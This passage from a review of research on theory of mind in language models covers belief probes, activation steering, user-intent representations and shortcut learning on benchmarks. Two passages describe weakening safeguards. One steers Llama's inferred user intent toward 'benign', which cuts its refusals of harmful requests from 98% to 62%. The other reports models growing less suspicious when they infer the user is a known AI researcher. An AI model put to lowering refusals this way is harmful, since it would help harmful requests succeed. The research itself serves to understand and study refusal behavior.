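On standard tasks, both Gemini models did better at acting than at answering belief questions, and GPT-5.4 did equally well at both. The gap on the hard tasks comes partly from how the researchers made them. An AI agent wrote new tasks using old ones as examples. For the hard set, 90% of the examples were tasks that models had failed to complete, compared with 80% for the standard set. This selects for tasks that are hard to carry out but not for hard belief questions, and the models answered those questions better on the hard set than on the standard set.

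Acting also gives a model more chances to go wrong. If a task takes ten decisions and an agent gets each one right 80% of the time, it will complete the task only 11% of the time, though it would score 80% on questions about any one decision. The scores are consistent with each set having about 40 tasks. If so, a model that completed none of them could still have a true success rate of up to about 7%, by the calculation used earlier for assistants with no recorded errors.

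Juneja and colleagues examined 40 individual failures and traced 37 to problems with who knew what. In one, an agent told its partners which cabinet to use after they had put the object on the wrong one and run out of messages. In another, an agent opened a fridge but never told the teammates who needed to know. Another agent had an important fact and very few messages. It sent the first message to someone it couldn't reach, then used the next to tell a reachable partner something irrelevant.

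Maria's assistant could fail in the same way after sending the right contract. If it doesn't tell her that the file in Drafts is no longer the signed one, she will still think it is, and her next request may be harder to interpret. Stronger models have been released since Juneja and colleagues ran these tests, so the scores are probably out of date, but the kinds of failure are still worth testing for.

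An agent can also know what someone thinks and wants without being able to tell what that person will do. In *DialToM*, Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models excerpts from real conversations, including counseling sessions, and most identified the speakers' mental states at least 80% of the time. The models then saw only a description of those mental states and had to pick the actual continuation from four options. Most scored near or below the 25% expected from guessing, though Gemini 3 Pro scored about 83%. Yadav and colleagues call this second task functional theory of mind, but by the definitions used here it still tests literal theory of mind, since the model takes no action itself. The task is also artificial because it withholds the conversation, which an assistant usually has.

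### When two principals disagree

The household agents share a goal, but an assistant may have two principals who want different things. A company that builds a product on a language model usually gives the model a *system prompt*, instructions that apply to every conversation. Suppose the prompt says the model is a friendly helper for young children, and a user asks whether to switch pension providers.

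A small exploratory experiment tested models on conversations that conflicted with the prompt's description of the user. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the user was discussing complex adult matters, but kept explaining them in a child's terms because of its instructions. When the prompt described the user as a beginner in English, it identified the user's writing as fairly complex but kept to simple words. It did adapt when the prompt described the user as an expert cardiologist and the conversation suggested otherwise. Llama 3.3 70B kept treating a user as a novice cook over many turns and showed no sign of detecting a mismatch.

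These results are closer to anecdotes than measurements, since DeepSeek completed only seven scenarios. Other language models played the users, and although they were supposed to drop hints, they often explicitly requested a different kind of answer, so some apparent adaptation may just have been compliance with a request. The experiment relied on DeepSeek's written reasoning to show what it had detected, and such reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

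The pension case differs from Mixtral's failure against a partner who only played rock, because DeepSeek drew the right conclusion about the user and gave a reason for not acting on it. This is poor functional theory of mind from the user's point of view, but it may be correct behavior from the company's. Calculating regret can't resolve this, because one must first decide whose reward counts.

The company may be mistaken about who is using its product, just as Maria was mistaken about the folder, so it also isn't enough to say that the company's instructions come first. If it wrote the prompt assuming that all its users would be children, it presumably wouldn't want an adult to get pension advice in baby talk. If it wants answers that are safe for children whoever seems to be typing, DeepSeek did what the company wanted. Even when the user's messages show that the prompt is wrong about the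 user, a model can't tell from them which of these the company had in mind.

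## What probes and interventions find inside language models

Sohail and colleagues couldn't look inside GPT-5, but other developers release their models in full, so researchers can record and alter what happens inside them. A language model splits text into *tokens* (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has an *activation*, a list of numbers (often several thousand) that the next layer works on. If a model keeps track of what Maria believes, her belief should leave some trace in these numbers.

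### Reading and changing activations

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information out of a model's activations. It usually takes a weighted sum of the numbers and turns it into a probability:

*p* = σ(*w*·*x* + *b*)

Here *x* is the activation, *w* a list of weights, *b* a constant, and σ a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. For Maria's assistant, *p* might be the probability that she thinks the signed contract is in Drafts. The weights *w* define a direction, and the further an activation lies in that direction, the higher the probability the probe assigns.

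*Steering* adds such a direction to the activations while the model is running, to see whether its behavior changes:

*x*′ = *x* + α*w*

where α sets the strength of the push. In *activation swapping*, researchers run the model on two texts and copy some of the activations from one run into the same place in the other. If this changes the answer in the way they predicted, the copied numbers carried the information that made the difference.

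A successful probe shows only that information is present in the model, and only an intervention can test whether the model uses it. A probe is like an auditor who works out what Maria has seen from her company's log of who opened which folder. Her assistant may never consult that log when it picks a file. A probe may also respond to wording rather than to what a character knows, for instance if the phrase "does not see" appears in every story about a mistaken character.

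Interventions can mislead too. A large enough change to a model's activations in almost any direction alters its behavior, so a steering experiment needs random changes of the same size for comparison. A researcher who searches thousands of dimensions for a combination that changes the answer may also find one that the model doesn't normally use. One check is to remove the information that combination carries during an ordinary run and see whether the behavior fails.

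### Oat milk or almond milk

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) reported early on that probes can decode characters' beliefs. In one of their stories, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker swaps it for almond milk, and Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The researchers gave Mistral-7B, a small open model, the story followed by a statement about what the pitcher contains. They trained probes on the activations of *attention heads*, the components that move information between tokens, to tell whether the statement was true and whether Noor would believe it.

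Many heads carried the truth of the statement. Most were no better than chance on Noor's belief, but a group in the middle layers gave over 80% accuracy. No single word gives this answer away, because it depends on which milk the statement names combined with whether Noor saw the swap. A weighted sum can't easily combine two cues in that way, so the model had probably combined them already. (It might have done so incidentally, since large networks mix many features that they never use.)

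Zhu and colleagues' probe could read a story character's belief well along one direction in Mistral, but pushing the model in that direction barely changed its accuracy on false-belief questions, which went from 33% to 30%. They suspected that a stronger signal about reality outweighed it. Pushing Mistral in a different direction, which picked out false statements that the character believes, raised accuracy on false beliefs to 66% and lowered it on true beliefs from 95% to 85%. The share of stories for which Mistral got both the true-belief and false-belief versions right rose from 31% to 58%.

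In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, the same kind of intervention raised accuracy on false beliefs from 47% to 74%. But accuracy on true beliefs fell by ten percentage points, and the share of stories for which the model got both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%. The intervention seems mainly to have made the model more likely to attribute false beliefs, whether or not the story supported them.

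The direction that Zhu and colleagues found with questions about beliefs also improved Mistral's predictions of what characters would do. The share of stories for which it got both versions right rose from 26% to 33%. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, researchers have since found that internal representations of other people's beliefs improve with model size and with training to follow instructions. These representations are also sensitive to changes of wording that shouldn't matter, while the representation of what is true stays fairly stable. The inconsistency in models' answers to altered stories is therefore at least partly present before they answer.

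### How a model finds the coffee

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how three open models work out what a character believes, something that probes don't explain. It covers Meta's Llama-3-70B in the most detail. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains.

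On their account, the model first labels each character, object and drink by its order of appearance within its category. Bob, the bottle and beer are each labeled first, and Carla, the cup and coffee are each labeled second. The model then copies the labels for Carla and the cup into the activation of the word "coffee", alongside that word's own label, which ties the three together.

When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their labels to the last token, where it produces its answer. Attention heads match these copies with the ones stored at "coffee" and retrieve the label "second drink". The model then uses this label to retrieve the word "coffee" itself. Prakash and colleagues call each of these retrievals a *lookback*. They suggest that models learn this method because the story comes before the question, so it is more practical to leave labeled information in place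 than to prepare an answer to every possible question.

For their best evidence, they wrote another story in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, and asked the same question, so the answer was "tea". Then they copied the activation of the last token from this story into the run on the original one. When they copied it from a layer after the 56th, the model answered "tea", as expected if that activation already held the answer, but when they copied it from layers 34 to 52, the model surprisingly answered "beer".

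Beer is the wrong answer in both stories, but the correct drink in the tea story is the first one mentioned. If the copied activation encoded "first drink", it would make the model choose the first drink in the original story, which is beer. It is hard to explain this result another way.

The model needs a further step when one character can see another. If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the correct answer to what Bob believes the cup contains changes from "unknown" to "coffee". Prakash and colleagues propose that the model assigns a separate label to the sentence about observing, which later tokens use to retrieve information about Carla and add it to what Bob knows.

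Researchers swapped a language model's activations between stories in which one character could see the other and stories in which that character could not. Swapping the activations for the sentence about observing changed the model's answer in layers 10 to 23. Swapping the activations for the question changed it only after layer 31. In the layers between, neither swap worked alone, but both together did. This fits a retrieval that depends on two copies of a label matching, since changing only one copy would break the match. It is less certain what the model retrieves. It is probably the label for Carla, one of the characters, but stories with only two characters can't confirm this.

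### Belief or bookkeeping?

Only the visibility step of this mechanism is specific to minds. The model could use the same labels and retrievals to answer "What did Carla put in the cup?" The prompt included instructions to track each character's beliefs and to answer "unknown" when a character has no belief. It also included the rule that characters form a belief only by doing something or observing it, so the model had to apply this rule but didn't have to come up with it.

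In these stories nobody changes a drink after pouring it, so characters can be ignorant but not mistaken. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also appears with the dataset that includes Noor's story, where characters have false beliefs. But their main experiments used 80 templated stories with questions the model had already answered correctly. They also chose models that were good at the task. When the story said who could see whom, Llama-3-70B answered correctly about 92% of the time, compared with 31% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1. The study therefore explains how a capable model gets such answers right, but not what happens when a model gets one wrong.

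In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) asked what is special about belief. They gave models from three families short texts in which Anna believes that a cup is blue but it is really red, and asked either what Anna thinks or what is true. They then searched the activations for the part that controlled the answer about Anna's belief. Swapping that part affected answers about reality roughly 90% as much as it affected answers about belief. The part apparently stores a color without specifying whether the color is believed or real.

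The choice between belief and reality happens at the end of the question, in a different part of the activations, which Steele and colleagues call a router. To test it, they copied this part from a text about another object in another color. Every time, the model's answer switched between the believed and real colors of the original cup, and never to the other object's color. So the copied activations determined which of the cup's colors the model reported, but did not encode a color themselves. Removing the belief router from an ordinary run of OLMo-2 lowered its accuracy on Anna's belief from 96% to zero, while removing a random part of the same size made almost no difference.

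The study also shows that a probe can read information from a place where that information doesn't control the answer. In one model, a probe could identify with perfect accuracy, from the activation of a color word, whether the word came from the clause about belief or the clause about reality. Yet swapping the part that stores the color didn't switch the model between the two clauses. A researcher who relied on the probe would have looked in the wrong place for what determines which clause the model uses.

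The stored color does respond to evidence. In another set of texts, Anna and Ben each paint the cup, and Carla sees only one of them do it. Changing whom Carla saw changed the model's answer about her belief in 99% of cases. The models also stored this inferred belief in much the same place as a belief the text stated outright.

According to Steele and colleagues, a companion study found the same arrangement for fiction, counterfactuals and other times. If so, a model treats "Anna thinks the cup is blue" much as it treats "in the film, the cup is blue", which supports the bookkeeping interpretation. *Mechanist* (2026), a report on an AI system that looks for mechanisms inside models, gives some evidence against that interpretation. It describes "belief heads" in the small Pythia models and confirms their role by disabling them. These heads develop during training at the same time as the ability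 to separate what people believe from general knowledge about the world. But a head that also handles fiction could pass this test, because the test contrasts belief with knowledge.

Bookkeeping can be part of belief tracking, though. Any system that tracks beliefs has to store who believes what, and it could use the same memory it uses for everything else. The stored content would be a model of belief if it followed what the person could have found out. The visibility step does this only for what a person sees, and only where the text states who saw what. That is closer to the patched rule about Maria's folders and emails than to a mechanism that would also handle a conversation over lunch. The experiments didn't test whether the mechanism can handle such cases.

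### The birdhouse

Following instructions depends on both what the user wants and what the user believes. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied people who show a model something they have made. Some want it recognized as an achievement, and others want it evaluated. In one message, the sender begins by saying that they don't usually share their work but are proud of this piece. In another, the sender asks for blunt criticism. Both senders end with the same words, presenting a birdhouse and saying that it works now.

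Kwon took the activation just before the model replied, where the immediately preceding words were identical for both intents. The probe could still have learned to recognize particular words from earlier in the message. To rule this out, Kwon wrote eight versions of each opening, trained the probe on seven pairs and tested it on the eighth. A classifier that only counted words got 48% right on this test, about chance. The probe got 100% right in all six models, which came from four families and had about 3 to 14 billion parameters.

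The probe also worked when both groups made a request, either for criticism or for celebration without any notes. Previously, only the people who wanted an evaluation had asked for anything, so the probe might have just detected a request. With both groups asking, it was still right at least 89% of the time in the four models tested, against 69% for counting words. It also worked when senders only hinted at what they wanted, by mentioning that the object was a birthday present for their mother or was going into a portfolio. Accuracy was then 87% to 95%, though counting words reached 65%.

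Three of the models honored the wish for recognition only 57% to 65% of the time. Kwon counted a reply as honoring it if the reply didn't offer feedback. Kwon then steered each model toward recognition.

| Model | Honored by default | Honored with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
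| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

In the two Qwen models where Kwon compared them at the same reply length, random pushes of the same size had less effect than steering did. Three people, including Kwon, judged a sample of replies without knowing which came from a steered model. By majority vote, steering raised the honoring rate in that sample from 71% to 100%.

Kwon concludes that the models represent what the sender wants but some of them fail to act on it. This looks like the gap between prediction and action in games, except that the evidence for what the model "knows" comes from its activations. Even the three models that did worst responded to the sender's intent, though not strongly enough. They offered feedback to between 35% and 43% of the people who wanted recognition, compared with about 70% to 80% of those who asked for criticism.

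Steering also didn't make the models follow intent in general. It made them act as though everyone wanted recognition. When Kwon applied the same steering to messages that asked for criticism, the share of replies that contained any criticism fell from roughly 80% to about 10% in the two smaller Qwen models, and from 68% to 42% in Llama. If half of all senders wanted recognition and half wanted criticism, steering would have lowered the share who got what they wanted from about 70% to just over half in those Qwen models, and left it at about 63% in Llama.

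A useful correction would have to detect the intent in each message and adjust the push to match. Kwon argues that the direction represents intent, because it is almost at right angles to the direction that separates replies with feedback from replies without it. That makes the two less likely to be the same, but it isn't decisive, because a push in a different direction can still suppress feedback through later layers.

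Kwon had to search across layers for a steering direction that worked. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe was perfectly accurate at layer 24, but steering there had almost no effect. Steering at layer 28 raised honoring to 100%. Kwon takes this as a sign that the model represents the intent several layers before using it, but notes that features the model does act on might show the same pattern. For two models, Kwon chose the layer using some objects and confirmed the effect on others. For the other four, Kwon chose the layer and measured the effect on the same items, so those results may be slightly inflated.

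The steering experiments also depend heavily on one pair of intents. Kwon tried another pair, wanting a difficulty heard and wanting it solved, with senders who never said which they wanted. The probe was 71% to 86% accurate, but steering in random directions affected the replies as much as steering in the learned direction. These experiments all used fairly small open models and mostly templated messages. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model also represented the intent almost perfectly, and its replies gave recognition 78% of the time when the sender wanted it, so the failure may be less common in larger models.

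An explicit instruction worked nearly as well as steering. When Kwon told Qwen2.5-3B how to treat the sender's intent, it honored the wish for recognition 93% of the time. A vaguer instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered the rate from 65% to 45%, apparently because it led this small model to offer tips as a way of being more helpful.

### A compact description of the user

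Kwon chose in advance which intents to look for in a message. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, tried to extract a broader picture of the user from ordinary conversations. They first asked a model multiple-choice questions after each conversation about 13 attributes of the user, including gender, income, education, emotional state, trust in AI and whether the user's intent was benign or adversarial. They used the model's answers as the target, whether or not they were true of the real user.

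They then used two copies of the model without changing either. One copy read the conversation, while the other saw only a question about the user. A small added component compressed the first copy's activation *h* from 4,096 numbers to 128, and another wrote the result into the second copy's activation *g*:

*v* = *Ah*

*g*′ = *g* + *Bv*

Training adjusted only *A* and *B*, until the copy without the conversation in its input gave nearly the same answers as the model with it. All of the copy's information about the user had to pass through *v*, which Holmov and colleagues call the user vector. Training used about 50,000 conversations, some from real chats and some from a collection of attempts to get models to misbehave.

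To change what a model inferred about a user, they took the difference between the average vectors of two groups, such as users the model classified as male and those it classified as female. They added this difference through *B* and measured how often the model's answer changed to the new value. For comparison, they did the same with uncompressed activations and random directions.

| Model | User vector | Ordinary steering | Random direction |
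|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

Probes read the model's beliefs slightly more accurately from the uncompressed activations than from the user vector, but steering with those activations worked much less well. As with Mistral and Noor, accurate probing did not guarantee effective steering. The comparison favors the user vector, because training had optimized *B* to change the answers to these same questions.

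The edits weren't precise. In Llama, changing one attribute also changed the model's answers about the other 12 in 37% of cases on average. Some of these extra changes may be reasonable, since a lower estimate of a user's wealth might well justify a different estimate of their education, but the average doesn't show how many are.

The refusal experiment is more informative because it measures behavior that the researchers didn't train for. They gave Llama harmful requests, nearly all of which it refused, and pushed its estimate of the user from adversarial toward benign without changing the requests.

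| What the researchers changed | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% |
| Inferred intent, from adversarial to benign | 62% |
| Inferred gender, from female to male | 87% |
| Random direction (average of three) | 87% |

Any push of this size lowered refusals by about 11 percentage points, so roughly 25 of the 36 points seem to be specific to the intent direction. Holmov and colleagues conclude that refusal depends partly on how the model represents the user. In a separate test on 390 prompts, they predicted with 88% accuracy whether Llama would refuse, based on the position of its user vector along this direction.

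The direction may not represent the user's intent, however. The directions for trust in AI, tolerance of errors and friendliness pointed almost the same way as the one for benign intent, so the model may represent little more than whether a user is generally good or bad. The direction could also reflect how harmful the request is. In training, the users whom Llama judged adversarial had presumably often made harmful requests, so steering toward "benign user" might also make the model treat the request as less harmful. Testing an innocent request from a user with a record of bad intentions, and a harmful one from a user with an obviously good reason, would help separate these explanations.

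Holmov and colleagues also found that probes trained on explicit statements, such as a user announcing that they don't have much money, scored 0.99 on similar statements but only 0.43 on beliefs that Llama had formed from natural conversations, where guessing would score about 0.34. The score balances missed cases against false alarms. This drop is a problem for studies that use templates. Kwon's probe, which was trained on templates, did correctly classify all 23 messages that Kwon wrote by hand, but those messages were much closer to the templates than a long conversation with a real user would be.

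### A Russian speaker who wasn't there

Researchers at Anthropic have looked for similar information in the company's much larger models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Leaving out something important makes the reconstruction worse, so training rewards descriptions that capture what the activation contains.

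The researchers used this method to investigate a fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in other languages, such as Russian, Korean or Arabic. In one case, the descriptions suggested the model had settled on the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker. The message mentioned vodka, but references to Russian appeared in the descriptions before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In all five conversations they examined, the descriptions pointed to the eventual language well before the model began to use it.

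The cause was faulty training data, in which someone had translated the users' messages into English but left the answers in the original language. A model trained on such examples does better if it can guess a user's native language from slight cues and reply in it. The result looks like an internal representation of the user that affects behavior, but it led the model to reply in a way the user didn't want. Finding a user model is therefore no guarantee that a system will follow the user's intent.

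The descriptions often contain plainly false details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rely on themes that recur across many tokens and check them by other means. In other experiments, they edited a description, turned it back into an activation and steered the model with the difference. When they changed a description so that even numbers brought a penalty instead of a reward, the model became much more likely to give the odd number the user had asked for. They didn't report such an edit for the imagined Russian speaker, so the evidence there is weaker than in Holmov and colleagues' refusal experiment.

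Behavioral evidence suggests that the refusal result isn't limited to small models. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found in *user awareness in frontier models* that models including Claude Sonnet 5 can be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests when they infer that the user is a well-known AI researcher. The effect varied by model and by researcher. It is what we would expect if the inferred identity influences how the models judge a request, though it doesn't show what happens inside them.

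### Which kind of "genuine" this is

These results bear most directly on whether language models have a mental-state model. The mechanisms that Prakash and Steele and their colleagues found meet the definition of one for beliefs, though only in a narrow setting. The mechanisms encode what a character believes, change when the text changes what the character saw, and determine the model's answer. Anyone who says that language models only match surface patterns has to explain why copying "first drink" from one story makes a model answer "beer" in another.

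But in those experiments, the model only gave a one-word answer about a character in a story, and none of the characters wanted anything. Kwon's experiments and those of Holmov and colleagues are about users and what they want, but the representations they found are coarser, and it is less clear what these represent or how the model normally uses them. None of these experiments found a single internal state that combined what a user believes with what the user wants and determined what the model did for that user.

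There is even less evidence of a causal theory like the one Muchovej and colleagues looked for. The direction that improved Mistral's answers about beliefs also improved its predictions of actions, which suggests that the model uses some of the same internal mechanisms for both. The improvement was small, though, and Steele and colleagues say they didn't test whether models predict actions from beliefs. Showing that a model's behavior is robust requires behavioral tests, and a study restricted to stories the model answers correctly can't show it. These methods also don't show whether a model understands people as humans do or has any experience of understanding them, and Prakash and colleagues warn against reading their findings that way.

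Finding a mental-state model in a system doesn't show that the system needs it. To test the model view, researchers would have to check whether the mechanism affects performance under new conditions. They could start by having an assistant choose a file for Maria, who doesn't know about the swap. During that run, they would copy in activations from a run with another user, Tom, who knows that a colleague has moved his budget. If the assistant then sent Maria's client the unsigned contract, the copied activations would have carried the information that the user knows about the move. If it looked for a budget, the researchers would have copied only Tom's answer.

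They could then repeat this with many assistants that handle familiar requests equally well, and compare those that choose a different file after the swap with those that don't. According to the model view, the assistants whose choices depend on such a state should do better when Maria learns about the swap in a way that was absent from their training.

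## Training experiments: when practice teaches shortcuts

The model view predicts that a system that has learned to give right answers without modeling minds will fail when conditions change. Researchers can test this without examining the system's internals, by choosing what it trains on and then testing it on something else. Most of these experiments use questions about stories, but a few train assistants to help someone.

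### Harder questions that became easier

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning. The model wrote out its reasoning before each answer and received a reward if the answer was right. In one experiment, they trained it on 900 questions from the Hi-ToM test about beliefs nested one to three levels deep, and in another, only on questions with four levels.

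| Training | 1st order | 2nd order | 3rd order | 4th order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
| Orders 1 to 3 | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |
| Order 4 only | 35.0% | 52.5% | 73.3% | 85.8% |

After training on first- through third-order questions, the model did best on fourth-order questions, which it had never practiced. Those should be the hardest for anyone who works through the nesting step by step, so the model had probably learned a pattern in how the stories were written.

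The training helped little on other tasks. Sarangi and Salam trained seven versions of the model on different combinations of three datasets and tested them on a fourth, OpenToM, which has longer stories about people who may or may not see someone move an object. They scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% for the untrained model. Practice on FANToM's yes-or-no questions raised accuracy on those questions to above 90%, but the model got no better at listing who knew what in the same kind of conversation.

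### Where the beans were when Nathan left

In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) report the same oddity in Hi-ToM. They checked the data by hand and found that nearly every question can be answered with one rule: give the object's location when the outermost person in the question left the room.

In a story in the style of Hi-ToM, Nathan, Emma and Jack are in a sunroom with some beans in a green crate. Nathan moves the beans to a red envelope and leaves. Emma moves them to a blue box and leaves, and then Jack moves them to a basket and leaves. Where does Nathan think Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are? Nathan last saw the beans in the envelope, with the other two watching, so the answer is the envelope. The rule gives the same answer faster. Nathan is the outermost person in the question, and the beans were in the envelope when he left, so there is no need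 to consider Emma or Jack.

The rule fails if we reverse the question and ask where Jack thinks Emma thinks Nathan thinks the beans are. Jack left last, when the beans were in the basket, but he had seen Nathan leave while they were in the envelope. Such questions must be rare in Hi-ToM, because Zhong and colleagues report that the rule scores 95% overall and 99% on third- and fourth-order questions. This fits the finding by You and colleagues that few of Hi-ToM's questions need as many steps as their wording suggests.

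Zhong and colleagues think the rule requires no genuine theory of mind. That is slightly too strong, because for a first-order question the rule is the right way to work out what Nathan believes. It becomes a shortcut when the question is also about what he thinks other people believe.

It is also unclear whether trained models use this rule. A model that used it would answer first-order questions correctly, but Sarangi and Salam's model fell from 65.8% to 35.0% on those questions after training only on fourth-order ones, so it must have learned something else. The rule shows that a model could solve Hi-ToM without nested reasoning, and the scores suggest there is more than one way to do so.

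### Looking for shortcuts before training

To audit a dataset for shortcuts, Zhong and colleagues gave a language model a small, varied sample of its questions and answers and asked it to propose rules that might predict the answers. They then wrote each rule as a short program and tested it on other questions from the dataset. A rule counted as a shortcut if its accuracy beat the baseline by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant. The baseline was random guessing or always giving the most common answer, whichever scored higher. With four equally common answers, for example, a rule would need at least 45% accuracy.

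The other part looks for giveaways in the wording. For a feature *Z* of an answer option, such as its length or how many words it shares with the story, they calculated

*I*(*Z*; *Y*) / *H*(*Y*)

where *Y* is whether the option is correct, *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about that, and *I*(*Z*; *Y*) is how much of the uncertainty disappears once *Z* is known. The ratio is 0 if the feature is useless and 1 if it gives the answer away. They averaged it over several features and flagged a dataset if the result was 0.15 or more.

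Four of the eight datasets failed the audit: Hi-ToM, FANToM, ToMi and ExploreToM. A program generated the stories in ExploreToM to be difficult for language models. In that dataset, 58% of the questions ask which room something is in, and naming the only or most prominent room in the story is right 98% of the time. For the other 42%, naming the last container mentioned is right 72% of the time. Together, the two rules answer about 87% of the questions correctly, and a third rule for questions about the beginning of the story raises this to 91%.

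Some of the rules are less damning than others. One ToMi rule is that if the question asks where something "really" is, the answer is the last container it was put in, which is where it really is. ToMi fails the audit partly because many of its questions aren't about beliefs. That is a fault in training data for theory of mind, but it isn't a shortcut for answering belief questions.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that questions about intentions are less open to shortcuts than questions about beliefs. This may be because a person's belief about where an object is usually depends on one event in the story, such as the last time they saw it, so a model can answer by using a rule to find that event. There may be no single event that reveals what the person is trying to do. Similarly, an assistant could use a rule about folders and emails to work out much of what Maria knows, but not why she wants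 the contract sent. However, the evidence comes mostly from comparing whole datasets, and the ones that passed may also differ from the others in ways besides question type.

### From ExploreToM to Hi-ToM

To find out what models learn from such data, Zhong and colleagues trained two Qwen models on ExploreToM and tested them on Hi-ToM. They used three training methods: *imitation* (learning to reproduce the correct answers), reinforcement learning with written reasoning, and reinforcement learning without it.

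| Training on ExploreToM | 3B model, ExploreToM | 3B model, Hi-ToM | 7B model, ExploreToM | 7B model, Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5% | 38.5% | 62.0% | 43.6% |
| Imitation | 96.4% | 32.5% | 95.8% | 34.2% |
| Reinforcement, with reasoning | 93.2% | 31.3% | 94.3% | 35.3% |
| Reinforcement, no reasoning | 95.8% | 32.0% | 96.1% | 34.0% |

Every method raised the smaller model's score from 49.5% to over 93% on the stories it had practiced but lowered its Hi-ToM score from 38.5% to below 33%. The larger model's Hi-ToM score fell even more. Sarangi and Salam saw a similar fall, from 44.4% to 37.1%, when they trained on ExploreToM and tested on Hi-ToM. The model view predicts this pattern for a system that has learned a shortcut.

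The low scores on Hi-ToM count against the trained models even though the test has a shortcut of its own, because a shortcut can only inflate scores. A model that had learned to track beliefs should do well with or without it. But the scores don't show exactly why the models failed. The two datasets also differ in style and format, and a model used to one kind of question may do badly on another for reasons unrelated to modeling minds.

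In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on a mixture of Hi-ToM and ExploreToM questions and found good transfer to ToMi. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's ToMi score rose from 54.7% to 74.0% with reinforcement learning and to 80.9% with imitation. But ToMi was among the datasets that failed the audit, so a model could score higher on it without getting better at reasoning about beliefs. Zhong and colleagues think shortcuts largely explain why imitation did as well as reinforcement learning in this study.

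Lu and colleagues' smaller models became more accurate while writing out less of their reasoning. One with 1.5 billion parameters nearly doubled its Hi-ToM score, from 40.7% to 79.2%, while its answers became 88% shorter. This is consistent with the model learning a shortcut but doesn't prove it, because a model can also use its activations to track what a character has seen without writing it down.

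### Practice on cleaner stories

Zhong and colleagues then repeated the training on the datasets that had passed the audit. On OpenToM, the 7B model scored 83.1% after imitation and 89.1% after reinforcement learning with written reasoning. The whole difference came from second-order questions and questions about a character's attitude. On first-order questions, both methods averaged 95%.

They also tested the OpenToM-trained models on new material. For one test, they used GPT-5 to move the stories from households to hospitals, museums and airports. For another, they used it to make small changes that reversed the right answer, such as turning "like" into "dislike". For a third, they trained new models on first-order questions only and tested them on second-order ones. ToMATO, which appears in the table, is a dataset of questions about conversations.

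| Test | Untrained | Imitation | Reinforcement, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM | 46.4% | 83.1% | 89.1% |
| New settings | 46.3% | 76.0% | 88.2% |
| Answer reversed | 46.0% | 66.0% | 81.2% |
| Second order, after first-order training | 45.7% | 65.3% | 74.3% |
| ToMATO | 67.5% | 56.8% | 70.4% |
| ExploreToM | 62.0% | 63.5% | 71.0% |

The reversed stories resemble the two versions of Maria's request. A model that gets 83.1% of the original stories and 66.0% of the reversed ones right must get both stories right in at least 83.1 + 66.0 − 100 = 49.1% of the pairs. It therefore also gets the reversed story right for at least 59% of the originals it answered correctly. For reinforcement learning with reasoning, the same calculation gives at least 79%.

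The results on other datasets are less impressive. The nine-point gain on ExploreToM is weak evidence, because three simple rules are enough to score 91% there. ToMATO is a better test, but the gain there was only three points. Imitation lowered the ToMATO score by more than ten points, so even data that pass an audit can teach habits that don't carry over to other datasets.

Reinforcement learning also doesn't deserve all the credit. When Zhong and colleagues used it without written reasoning, the 7B model scored 78.7% on OpenToM, lower than with imitation, so writing out the reasoning seems to matter a great deal. The imitation models saw only correct answers, never worked examples of how to reach them. Imitating good written reasoning might have worked as well as reinforcement learning with reasoning, but Zhong and colleagues left out that comparison because such examples are expensive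 to collect.

These results are encouraging compared with Sarangi and Salam's flat ones. Both teams started from the same 7B model and rewarded it for correct answers after written reasoning, but Sarangi and Salam trained it only on datasets that later failed the audit. In their title, they attribute their results to the model's size, but the data may have mattered more.

This result fits the behavior view, because better data made the model more reliable under new conditions without anyone having to design a representation of beliefs. Someone who holds the model view can reply that better data may have worked by making the model track beliefs. Good transfer can't settle the disagreement, because a broader rule that isn't a model of minds would also transfer.

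However, if a model writes that Ruben last saw the grapes in the envelope and then answers on that basis, the sentence serves as a model of his mental state. Zhong and colleagues removed the final answers from the trained model's reasoning on OpenToM and gave the rest to the untrained model. Its accuracy rose from 46.4% to 74.7%, so the reasoning contained useful information. That doesn't prove that the trained model relied on it, and in about 15% of the trained model's errors, it reasoned correctly and then chose the wrong option.

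They also tried rewarding the model for correctly stating whose belief each question was about and what the belief concerned. This raised its OpenToM score only from 89.1% to 90.6%.

### Guessing a goal in time to help

Answering questions about Ruben's grapes is very different from helping someone. In *MindZero*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models to infer a person's goal while the person is acting, so that a helper could join in. They trained the models without labels for the person's goals or beliefs. Such labels are hard to get outside a simulation.

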